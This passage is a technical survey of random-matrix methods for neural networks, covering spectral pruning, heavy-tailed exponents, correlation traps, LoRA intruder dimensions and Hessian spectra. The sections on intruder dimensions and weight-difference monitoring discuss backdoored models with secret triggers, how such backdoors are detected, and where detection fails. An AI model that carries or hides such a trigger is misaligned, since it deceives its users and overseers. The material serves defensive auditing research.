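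- The hybrid uses magnitude pruning while few weights are missing and switches to SER later.

The table gives the accuracy after pruning and a short round of fine-tuning. Sparsity is the share of weights equal to zero.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Direct removal | SER | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.65% | 84.77% | 84.66% | 84.81% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% | 78.01% |

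Using the spectrum improves pruning, especially at high sparsity. Direct removal beats magnitude pruning by 0.9 percentage points at 50% sparsity and by 4.1 at 70%. SER adds another 6.4 points at 70% by restoring weights that the initial cut removed, which is a reason not to treat the edge as a strict boundary between structure and noise. Berlyand and colleagues call literal removal below the edge too coarse for this kind of model, and write that their paper "does not claim that every sub-edge direction is noise". The table does not show how much of SER's advantage comes from the Marchenko–Pastur fit, since the restoration step might work well with layer budgets chosen another way.

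Their theory does not require the removed part to be noise either. For each training example, it bounds how far the removal can move the network's output scores. If no score moves by more than 1 and the top score leads by more than 2, the prediction cannot change. The bound depends on how strongly the later layers amplify the change. Berlyand and colleagues have not estimated this amplification for modern transformer blocks, so the guarantee remains unverified for ViT-B/16.

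Successful pruning shows that a network can perform well without the removed weights, at least after some retraining, but not that those weights were random. If two units have learned to detect the same feature, either one can be removed. Fine-tuning after each round of pruning can also rebuild something the removal destroyed. Even removing half the weights is a smaller change than it sounds, because in a Gaussian matrix the half closest to zero holds only about 7% of the squared norm.

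Larger networks generally lost less accuracy. At 50% sparsity with the hybrid method, DeiT-Tiny, the smallest of three related models, lost 4.5 points, DeiT-Small lost 2.6, and DeiT-Base lost 1.7. Berlyand and colleagues suggest that larger matrices have a sharper Marchenko–Pastur edge and may contain more random-like material. Larger networks may also have more duplicated features, which would produce the same trend. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from accuracy after pruning, but they could use the saved starting weights to check whether the removed part resembles the original random numbers.

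## Heavy tails, overfitting and tampering as causes of departures

A network can depend on memorized examples or planted behaviour as well as on useful features. Memorization, tampering and the choice of training method can all cause departures from the random baseline. Researchers have argued most about heavy tails, where the density falls off slowly with no clear edge and no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits.

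### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based a theory on these tails in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort trained layers into five stages and one failure, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) summarizes as follows.

1. Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.
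2. Bleeding-out: a few values appear just outside the bulk.
3. Bulk plus spikes: clear outliers stand apart from the bulk.
4. Bulk decay: the upper edge of the bulk dissolves into a tail.
5. Heavy-tailed: the whole upper part of the spectrum looks like a power law.

The failure is rank collapse, in which many singular values fall to zero. Martin and Mahoney argue that training regularises a network even without an explicit penalty on the weights, and that this effect is strongest in the heavy-tailed stage.

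*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) measures the tail with an exponent α. The upper part of the density of the squared singular values λ is roughly proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Across nearly 10,000 layers from more than 50 network designs, the fitted α was between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of layers and below 2 in another 10–20%. Smaller exponents correlated with better performance on new data, so anyone who has the weights can score a model without its training or test data.

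In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) offer a theory of why the score works. They treat a layer as a student learning to match an unknown teacher, and write the layer's quality as an integral over random matrices. For large matrices, this integral reduces to an expression in the R-transform, the function that adds under free convolution. They conclude that learning is ideal at α = 2 and that a network with α below 2 is overfitting. A power law with α at or below 2 also has an infinite mean, so the few largest singular values hold a large share of the squared norm however large the matrix is.

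Martin and Hinrichs derive a second condition for ideal learning, which agreed well with α = 2 in a three-layer network and in large pretrained models. However, both conditions come from the same spectrum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with test accuracy would be. The theory also takes the trained spectrum as its input, so it does not explain how training produces the tail.

### How the fit affects the exponent

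A common way to fit α is the Hill estimator. Sort the squared singular values from largest to smallest, choose how many to use, k, and compute

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₖ₊₁), with the sum running over the k largest values.

The choice of k hardly affects α for a true power law, but it affects α a great deal for pure noise. In a large square matrix that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, the top half of the values gives α ≈ 2.1 and the top tenth gives α ≈ 6.5. An untrained layer would therefore score close to the supposed ideal if α were fitted to the top half. Researchers should report α for several values of k, and for a noise matrix of the same shape.

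α also depends on the shape of the matrix. For a noise matrix with 512 rows and 100 columns, the top half of the values gives α ≈ 3.8 instead of 2.1, because the singular values of a tall matrix are closer together. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual score could class a layer of exactly this shape as undertrained, even though it belongs to a well-trained image classifier. To correct for this, they cut every weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same aspect ratio, pool the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit α to the pool.

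Hu and colleagues tested the corrected score by using it to decide how much to prune from each layer of LLaMA-7B. At 80% sparsity, the perplexity was 79.4, compared with 96.0 for the uncorrected score. Both pruned models are badly damaged, but the improvement suggests that matrix shape had been distorting the scores. The correction doesn't settle the choice of k. It also doesn't show that the tail is a power law, since other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look the same over the range a weight matrix provides.

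### Other causes of heavy tails

The broad signals of extensive rank described earlier can stretch a bulk without producing a power law. Hodgkinson and colleagues compare several explanations for tails that do look like a power law. Martin and Mahoney originally compared a layer of AlexNet to a matrix of independent, heavy-tailed entries, which has a heavy-tailed spectrum. But the entries of trained weight matrices are mostly not heavy-tailed, so the tail must come from how the entries are arranged.

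The training algorithm may also cause heavy tails. Kothapalli et al. (2025), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, produced them in two-layer networks by using large learning rates, with no random noise in the gradients. The data are a third possible cause, since the covariance matrices of many large datasets have power-law spectra. However, if the data were the only cause, different network designs trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents, and Hodgkinson and colleagues note that they do not.

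Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that training restricts the eigenvectors, which weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. In an ordinary random matrix of real numbers, the joint density of the N eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, which makes small gaps rare. Their model raises this factor to the power κ/N. A very large κ gives the Marchenko–Pastur law, while a small κ gives a heavy tail that eventually falls off exponentially. With κ between 0.001 and 5.5, the model reproduces the spectral shapes of the later stages.

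These values conflict with the measured gaps. For 1,000 eigenvalues and κ = 5.5, the power is 0.0055, so there is almost no repulsion and the gaps should follow something close to a Poisson distribution. Yet Thamm and colleagues found gaps that matched the Wigner surmise in all 22 trained matrices they tested, including matrices from AlexNet. Hodgkinson and colleagues present their formula as an approximation, and it may describe the density well without describing the mechanism that produces it.

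*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the trained spectrum of a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. The network learns a target matrix whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−b). The learned matrix is proportional to WᵀW, and its spectrum is the free convolution of the target's spectrum with a semicircle, shifted left by an amount that depends on weight decay, with negative values set to zero.

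Defilippis and colleagues thus derive the baseline of structure plus free noise instead of assuming it. The noise comes from label errors and the limited number of examples, not from the starting weights, which have no influence on the solution they analyze. The bulk is noise that the network learned, and useful features too weak to escape it are lost.

With enough data, the learned spectrum has a heavy tail with α = 1 + 1/b, so the exponent is a property of the task. If b = 1, for example, α is 2 and stays at 2 as more data reduces the error. The presence of the tail is still informative, because it appears only when the network has recovered most of the target. The number of outliers can also mislead. When the amount of data is just enough for the network to fit its noisy labels, the number of outliers grows while the error rises, because the bulk is fitting more and more of the label noise.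 These results rely on equations outside the range where they have been proved, but simulations with up to 800 inputs agree closely.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, replace the exponent with a score derived from Bayesian statistics. Apart from a constant, it is

½ [c · mean(λ) − mean(ln λ) − ln c],

where λ runs over the squared singular values of the last layer, c is a scale parameter, and lower is better. To compare finished image classifiers, they choose the c that minimizes each model's score. The score then depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of λ to its geometric mean. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models.

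This ratio is smallest when all the singular values are equal, so heavier tails do not necessarily improve the score. The ratio also depends on the layer's shape. In pure noise, it is about 1.35 for a 2,048 by 1,000 layer and 2.48 for a 1,024 by 1,000 layer, so a model with more features could score better for that reason alone. Neither this score nor the older ones worked for vision transformers or for models trained with dropout just before the last layer.

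Wilson and colleagues also followed image classifiers through training and reported that test error was lowest at a predicted "optimal heaviness". But they set c to 1/mean(λ) at the epoch with the lowest test error. If only the scale of the spectrum changes between epochs, this choice guarantees that the score reaches its minimum at that same epoch. The match therefore partly results from how c was chosen, and they list the need to tune c afterwards as a limitation.

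### Correlation traps

Shuffling the entries of a heavy-tailed layer normally restores the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, because it destroys the arrangement of entries that produced the tail. Prakash and Martin look for layers where an outlier remains after the shuffle. They call such an outlier a correlation trap and propose it as a sign of overfitting that can be detected from the weights alone.

A few huge entries are enough to cause a trap. A single entry of size t is a spike of strength t, whose singular vectors each point along one coordinate axis. Shuffling moves the entry to another row and column without changing the spike's strength. In the earlier 3,072 by 768 layer, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, an entry of 1.5 produces an outlier at about 1.99 both before and after the shuffle. Shuffling would destroy a learned pattern of the same strength spread over all the weights.

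A single entry of a p by q matrix produces an outlier only if it exceeds about (pq)^(1/4) times the noise's standard deviation. This factor is 39 for the example layer and 14 for a 200 by 200 layer. Somewhat smaller entries can also form a trap if several of them are in the same row or column. A trap is therefore evidence of extreme weights and, despite its name, doesn't require them to be correlated.

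Prakash and Martin studied traps in grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. When they kept training long after that, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed high, a decline they call anti-grokking. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic), and an eight-layer language model that learned to combine invented facts. The averages for modular addition were as follows.

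| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Anti-grokking | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

The digit network had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on 1,000 images for 10 million steps, starting with weights eight times their usual size. It too had no traps until the late decline, when its first layer had an average of 7.5. With weight decay, the average was 2 and test accuracy fell much less. In the language model, traps appeared at about the time the test loss was lowest.

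The timing is impressive, but the method misses the overfitting in the early phase. Before grokking, the modular-addition network fitted its training data perfectly and got most test examples wrong, yet it had no traps, so traps seem to indicate a particular kind of late damage.

The average norm of the weights, a simpler measure, might also detect anti-grokking. Prakash and Martin changed the overall scale of the digit network's weights to rule out an effect of weight size, and traps still appeared only in anti-grokking. However, the average norm in this test was 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 in anti-grokking, when accuracy fell.

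The best evidence that a trap can do harm comes from the digit network, which had begun to label many images as a 5. Replacing one trap direction in its first layer with a random vector greatly reduced this bias. More often, removing a trap lowered accuracy further or had little effect. Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it either raises or lowers test accuracy, so some of the traps they call harmful contribute to the network's accuracy.

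Prakash and Martin do not give a false-alarm rate. None of the three networks had traps while it was generalizing well, but the networks were small and trained on artificial or very small datasets. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They write that the traps alone do not establish harmful behaviour. A large model could have a few extreme weights for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and estimating the false-alarm rate would require large models known not to be overfitted.

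### Intruder dimensions

People who download a model often want to know whether someone has tampered with it. If the original weights are available, they can look for directions that fine-tuning added. The clearest case is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains few parameters because it leaves the pretrained matrix W fixed and adds a matrix of rank r, often between 16 and 256. The change can then be treated as a small set of spikes, with W as the noise.

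*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the ten strongest singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors it had before fine-tuning. A new vector is an intruder dimension if its cosine with every old vector is below a cut-off. This definition uses no random-matrix baseline. LoRA models had intruder dimensions, while models in which fine-tuning could change every weight freely did not.

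In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) apply Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's outlier condition to the measured singular values of the pretrained matrix, without assuming a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The condition gives the strength at which an update in generic position should produce an outlier. With a finite list of singular values, the averages in the condition are infinite at the largest value, so Xie and Alanwar evaluate them slightly above it.

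To find the true threshold, they scaled each update up and down and noted when an intruder first appeared. In 9,840 scans of layers from 18 LoRA fine-tunes, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the median threshold of each fine-tune for all its layers achieves 83%. Unlike the prediction, though, this guess requires the scans themselves and cannot rank the layers. The predicted thresholds also separated layers with intruders from layers without them at the strength actually in use, with an average AUC of 0.89. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen layer with an intruder ranks above one without, so 0.5 is chance.)

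Real intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. The error measures how far fine-tuning departs from free independence. Including the strongest spike's actual alignment with the pretrained singular vectors in the calculation removes about half of the error, and including the other spikes as well removes about half of the remainder.

Intruders are a poor sign of tampering, since harmless fine-tuning produces them too. In rank-256 fine-tunes on ordinary tasks, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B. Xie and Alanwar link intruders to forgetting instead. When they strengthened the Mistral update only in layers above the predicted threshold, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340. The same amount of change in the other layers raised it only to 39.

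This test can miss full fine-tuning. In two models, full fine-tuning spread each matrix's change over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest direction typically had less than 1% of the strength needed to produce an outlier. A behaviour planted this way could leave the trained matrix's spectrum almost unchanged.

### Monitoring the weight difference

Subtracting the original weights removes the bulk that hides such a change. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the difference ΔW for two matrices in every layer and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference. While the model runs, they record the cosine between its internal activations and each of these directions. They flag any input that moves a cosine outside the range seen so far, then widen the range.

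This rule limits false alarms without a model of the noise. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the n-th one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 ordinary inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which make them drop their safety rules when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and on models that had undergone unlearning, or training to forget a topic. The second column of the table gives the share of triggered or forgotten-topic inputs that the method flagged by the end of the model's answer.

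| Change to the model | Inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added with LoRA, five triggers | 100% for four triggers, 66.7% for the fifth | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor added with full fine-tuning, three triggers | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor added through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning, three methods | 36.2%, 91.0% and 95.4% | 0.74–1.79% |

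The weakest backdoor result came from trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats. The result was much better with other trigger words. On the models with poisoned feedback, a leading method that uses only a model's outputs caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate.

These results are strong, but detection depends on inputs as well as weights. The method can flag a trigger when someone uses it, but an audit of a collection of chats cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. The strongest directions of ΔW can also be benign. In ordinary chat models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, Zhong and Raghunathan found such directions for refusing requests, solving mathematics problems and using emoji.

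The main method uses no random-matrix baseline. It keeps 20 directions per matrix whether or not they stand out from the rest of ΔW, so an outlier threshold could help choose how many to keep. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method on the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the originals, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

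## Applying the method to the Hessian of the loss

Researchers have also compared the Hessian with a random baseline, but this is harder than for a weight matrix because the Hessian's entries are not initialized at random. Any randomness in them comes from the weights and the training data, which also contain structure. *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri, 2017) nevertheless models the Hessian as a sum of two freely independent random matrices.

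### The two parts of the Hessian

Suppose a network has q weights and makes p errors e₁, …, eₚ, one for each output on each training example. With the squared-error loss L = (1/2p) Σ eᵢ², differentiating twice gives

H = JᵀJ + K, with K = (1/p) Σ eᵢ∇²eᵢ.

Row i of J is the gradient of eᵢ, divided by √p. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, contains only first derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues. The second part weights second derivatives by the errors, so it can contribute positive or negative curvature.

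A network with two weights shows what each part of the Hessian does. Let its output be w₁w₂ and the target 1, so that e = w₁w₂ − 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the gradient and JᵀJ are both zero, and K has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so this point is a saddle. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the error is zero, K vanishes, and JᵀJ has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount, which leaves the product unchanged to first order.

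The cross-entropy loss used for classification splits in a similar way, with extra factors that depend on the predicted probabilities. With this loss, K remains even after the network labels every training example correctly, because the probabilities never quite reach 1. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 0.001. The Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower.

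### Adding the parts freely

Pennington and Bahri took J to be a matrix of independent Gaussian noise, which makes JᵀJ a Wishart matrix, with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. They took K to be a Wigner matrix, a symmetric noise matrix with a semicircular spectrum. The mean squared error is 2L, so they gave the semicircle a variance of 2L. With A = p/q and σ = 1 for J, the R-transforms add up to

R(w) = 1/(1 − w/A) + 2Lw.

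The Stieltjes transform G of the Hessian then satisfies

z = 1/G + 1/(1 − G/A) + 2LG,

which is a cubic equation for G. The edges of the bulk lie where dz/dG = 0. Requiring the lower edge to be exactly at zero gives the critical loss

L_c = [1 − 20/A − 8/A² + (1 + 8/A)^(3/2)] / 16.

Below the critical loss L_c, all eigenvalues are positive, so every critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a minimum. Above L_c, some eigenvalues are negative and the critical points are saddles. For A = 4, L_c is about 0.044.

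Just above L_c, the share of negative eigenvalues grows like (L − L_c)^(3/2). The lower edge moves below zero by a distance proportional to L − L_c, and the density rises from the edge like a square root, so the area below zero grows as the 3/2 power of that distance. For A = 4, about 0.22% of the eigenvalues are negative when the loss is 10% above L_c, and about 0.57% when it is 20% above.

The threshold exists only if there are more errors than weights. If A, the ratio of errors to weights, is below 1, a fraction 1 − A of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are zero, and adding any small semicircle pushes half of these below zero. VGG-16 has about 15.3 million weights, and CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images and 100 classes, gives about 5 million errors, so A is about one third. Under the theory, about a third of the eigenvalues would then be negative at any small positive loss.

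Training also violates the assumptions behind the calculation:

- Images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so the rows of J are not independent.
- The entries of K are not independent either. In a ReLU network, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer until a hidden unit switches on or off, so K has blocks of zeros along its diagonal.
- The two parts depend on the same weights and inputs. At a critical point Jᵀe = 0, so the errors that weight K are perpendicular to every column of J.

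These relations don't necessarily change the spectrum of the sum. For a small network, a researcher could test free independence by rotating K at random before adding it to JᵀJ, as in the control for weight matrices.

### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The full Hessian H of VGG-16 would have about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill nearly a petabyte. Multiplying H by a vector v does not require storing H, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the spectrum from such products.

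1. Start from a random unit vector v₁.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, remove the components along the earlier vectors, and rescale the rest to length one. Repeat this m times.
3. Write down how H acts within the space of these m vectors. The result is a small m by m matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and next to it.
4. Compute its eigenvalues. Each one marks a position on the spectrum, and the squared first entry of its eigenvector gives the share of the spectrum to place there.

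The method works because a random vector has about equal weight on every eigenvector of H, so v₁ᵀHᵏv₁ is close to the average k-th power of the eigenvalues. The m weighted points reproduce v₁ᵀHᵏv₁ exactly for k up to 2m − 1. *WinQ* (2026), which applies the method to language models, then replaces each point with a narrow Gaussian to get a smooth curve.

Lanczos finds the largest and smallest eigenvalues first, so it can locate a strong outlier even among 15 million eigenvalues. It describes the rest of the spectrum with at most m points. Only the outermost few of the m points are accurate eigenvalues, and the smoothing can hide a narrow gap in the bulk. Rounding errors also make the vectors v₁, v₂, … gradually lose orthogonality, and the algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again. These "ghost" copies can look like extra outliers unless the program repeatedly makes the vectors orthogonal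 again.

Another difficulty with ReLU networks is that averaging computed Hessians over more data need not give the Hessian of the expected loss. A more accurate eigenvalue method would not fix this. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) shows the problem with the average of max(0, x − w) over a standard Gaussian x. The second derivative of this average with respect to w is the Gaussian density at w, which is 0.40 at w = 0. For any single x, however, the function consists of two straight lines, and automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of zero.

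### Real spectra against the two ensembles

Granziol used Lanczos to compute the Hessian spectra of VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, a deep residual network, after training on CIFAR-100. An earlier theory by Anna Choromanska and colleagues had compared the loss to the energy of a disordered magnet, which implies that the spectrum of the whole Hessian is a semicircle. Instead, both networks' spectra had a tall peak at zero, a lopsided bulk and outliers on both sides. Even after allowing for the outliers, the remaining bulk was not a semicircle.

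The two parts of VGG-16's Hessian did not fit Pennington and Bahri's model either. With A = 1/3 and σ = 1, a Marchenko–Pastur law has two thirds of its eigenvalues at zero, none between 0 and about 0.54, and the rest in a broad bulk. The spectrum of the measured Gauss–Newton matrix had no gap, and most of its nonzero eigenvalues were close to zero. The error-weighted part had a sharp peak near zero and long flanks instead of a semicircle. The size of the matrices cannot explain these differences, because with 15 million weights a true Wishart or Wigner matrix would follow its limiting curve closely.

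Granziol proposed products of several random matrices and very sparse random matrices as better models, since the spectra of both peak at zero. The product formula fitted the error-weighted part well by eye. However, it describes the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric product, whereas the Hessian is symmetric and has real eigenvalues. On the real line, the formula for two or more factors has an infinite integral near zero, so it can describe only the sides of the peak. The evidence for these replacements is weaker than the evidence against the original ensembles.

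In *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021) computed exact Hessians for networks with up to 20,060 weights, since Lanczos cannot resolve individual gaps between eigenvalues. They trained the networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a table of bicycle rentals. The eigenvalue densities looked nothing like a semicircle, but the gaps followed random-matrix statistics in every case. Trained and untrained networks gave the same result, so the gaps are no better at detecting learning in the Hessian than in weight matrices.

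Some of this agreement may come from rounding errors. The researchers discarded only eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰, which is far below the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic. For logistic regression on the digits, a batch of 64 images can produce at most 576 nonzero eigenvalues out of 7,850. Any others above the cut-off were rounding errors, which can behave like the eigenvalues of a small random matrix. The agreement on whole datasets is more convincing, because the number of images limits the rank much less there. A cut-off set relative to the largest eigenvalue would show whether rounding errors contribute to the agreement.

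### Outliers from classes and from symmetry

Levent Sagun and colleagues noticed that the number of outliers in a classifier's Hessian closely matches the number of classes. Vardan Papyan traced this to the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has a convenient form for a classifier with C classes. Each training example contributes one vector d_c for every possible label c, namely the gradient that the loss would have if c were the correct label. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the average over examples of

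Σ_c p_c d_c d_cᵀ,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to label c.

Papyan grouped these vectors by the example's true class and the possible label. If the vectors in a group are similar, the group's mean accounts for much of their contribution. Averaging these means within each true class leaves C vectors, which can produce at most C large eigenvalues. The differences between groups of the same true class produce up to about C² smaller ones, and the scatter inside the groups forms the bulk. CIFAR-100 would have about 100 outliers, each reflecting what the gradients of one class have in common.

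In Papyan's measurements, the outliers came from the Gauss–Newton matrix alone. Granziol also found smaller ones in the error-weighted part of VGG-16's Hessian. In either case, the outliers depend on the data as well as on what the network has learned. Images of ships differ on average from images of frogs, so their gradients can differ on average before the first training step. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025) derives detection thresholds for the Hessians of simple networks with random starting weights. An outlier in a trained network's Hessian is therefore evidence of learning only if it was absent, or clearly different, before training.

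Arjevani objects that the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. When a three-layer network learns a regression task with d inputs and a single output, the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. The large cluster of eigenvalues near zero remains even when there are far more examples than weights, so a shortage of data cannot explain it. The same pattern also appears in networks with only two inputs, where formulas for infinitely large matrices are of little use.

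Arjevani explains the pattern by symmetry. If exchanging two inputs, or two classes, leaves the Hessian unchanged, some of its eigenvalues must be equal. For example, in a three-layer network that separates two Gaussian clouds and has no biases in its last layer, the nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs of equal values. Restoring the biases breaks the symmetry, and the largest pair splits into two outliers. With k clouds, an eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers, which is close to the pattern Sagun and colleagues observed, with about as many outliers as classes. The theory also predicts a cluster near zero at random starting weights, where a wide network's average Hessian has a tiny eigenvalue repeated very many times.

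On this account, the symmetries of the task and the network make the spectrum depart from a random baseline, and the explanation does not require a signal hidden in noise. The detailed proofs cover small networks and artificial data, and Arjevani only sketches the extension to convolutional networks and transformers.

### Noise from small batches

In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) moved the noise to a more natural place. A Hessian computed on a batch of b examples differs from the one for the whole data distribution because the batch is a random sample. They write

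H_batch = T + s(b)X,

where T is the true Hessian, X is a noise matrix and s(b) shrinks as the batch grows. T has a few spikes, and nearly all its other eigenvalues are zero. The spectrum of X can have almost any smooth shape, so the model does not depend on the semicircle that Granziol had ruled out.

Let g be the Stieltjes transform of T's bulk and R the R-transform of the scaled noise. By the subordination rule for outliers given earlier, a spike θ produces an outlier at

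λ = θ + R(g(θ)),

provided that this point lies outside the bulk. It would be wrong to merge T's bulk with the noise and then apply the simpler condition G(λ) = 1/θ, with G the Stieltjes transform of the merged bulk. The spikes and the bulk of T have perpendicular eigenvectors, so they are not in generic position relative to each other. In the earlier example of a ±1 matrix with an extra eigenvalue of 1.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the shortcut puts the outlier at 2.17 instead of 1.80.

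For large spikes, the formula is approximately

λ ≈ θ + s(b)m + s(b)²k(1/θ + δ/θ²),

where m and k are the mean and variance of X's spectrum, and δ is the average eigenvalue of T's bulk. If the examples are independent, s(b) should be 1/√b. Suppose θ = 10, δ = 0, and X has a semicircular spectrum with standard deviation 20. The outlier is then at 12.5 for a batch of 16, at 10.6 for a batch of 64 and at 10.2 for a batch of 256. With a batch of 4, the spike is exactly at the detection threshold. Small batches therefore make the loss look more sharply curved than it is, until the outlier disappears into the bulk.

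Baskerville and colleagues assume that the noise matrix X satisfies quantum unique ergodicity, a weaker condition than exact rotational symmetry. It requires that, when X is large, the squared overlaps between any fixed direction and a few of X's eigenvectors, multiplied by the size of the matrix, behave like squares of independent Gaussian numbers. The direction therefore cannot lie mostly within the span of a few eigenvectors.

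The proof compares X with a second matrix that has the same eigenvalues but uniformly random eigenvectors. Under the new condition, replacing one with the other does not change the limiting spectrum of the sum, so free convolution still predicts it correctly. The proof also requires that X's spectrum hardly vary between draws. In simulations with 500 by 500 matrices, the spectra for several kinds of non-Gaussian noise closely followed the predicted curves.

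The condition remains an assumption for neural networks. Mathematicians have proved it for symmetric noise matrices with independent entries, but the entries of a Hessian depend strongly on each other. Papyan's class structure also gives a reason to doubt it. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 contains 6.4 examples of each class on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If each class contributes its own strong direction, the strength of that direction varies by over a third between batches. This part of the noise lies along the spikes, although the condition requires the noise to be unrelated to them.

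### The batch-size test

Baskerville and colleagues tested the outlier formula on two CIFAR-100 classifiers (VGG-16 and WideResNet-28×10) and a small fully connected network for handwritten digits. By the end of training, the networks' test accuracies were about 75%, 80% and 95%, respectively. At regular intervals, the researchers used the Lanczos algorithm to compute the Hessian's five largest eigenvalues for a range of batch sizes, with ten random batches of each size, and fitted the approximate formula to the averages.

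| Network | Before training | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28×10 | Excellent | Reasonable, but much worse than at the start | Good again at epochs 250 and 300 |
| VGG-16 | Excellent | Reasonable until about epoch 225 | Almost complete failure at epoch 300 |
| Small fully connected network | Excellent | Poor by epoch 1 | Too poor to interpret the fitted values |

The failures are more informative than the successes because the formula is flexible. At each epoch, the researchers fitted nine numbers: five spikes, three constants for the noise and the bulk, and the power of b in s(b). Many smooth curves that fall with batch size could pass the test. When the formula fails, at least one assumption must be wrong. The noise may change shape with batch size instead of only shrinking, the true Hessian may not be close to low rank, or the eigenvectors may not satisfy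 the ergodicity condition.

The fitted values also cast doubt on some of the good fits. The average batch Hessian is the true Hessian, so the noise should average to zero and m should be zero. In the fits, m started near zero and generally grew during training. Independent sampling also implies a power of 1/2 for b in the size of each entry's fluctuations, but the best power was often different, even for the residual network. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers report that 1/2 fits roughly best. The growth in m and the differing powers suggest that the extra parameters were compensating for something the model leaves out.

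One possible explanation is that the examples contribute unevenly. A training image that the network classifies with near certainty adds almost nothing to the Gauss–Newton matrix, so a few uncertain images can dominate late in training. A small batch usually contains none of them and occasionally contains one, which changes the shape of the noise as well as its size. But this should also affect the residual network, where the late fit was good. Baskerville and colleagues instead suggest that residual networks have simpler loss surfaces and that the small network has too few weights for the theory.

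The quality of the fit also does not show whether a network has learned its task. Both CIFAR-100 classifiers had learned theirs by epoch 300, but only one matched the formula. A mismatch in this test is therefore evidence against the noise model rather than evidence of learned structure.

### Trained language models

Since 2025, researchers have estimated Hessians for much larger models. *HessFormer* (2025) reached 70 billion parameters, but ghost eigenvalues kept it to ten Lanczos steps. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, published a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, also from ten steps. It has large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the Wikipedia text they used. Ten steps give at most ten points per starting vector, far too few to compare the shape of a bulk with a theoretical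 curve. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses 1,200 steps and stores every vector to keep them perpendicular. It examines both the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, looking for power laws.

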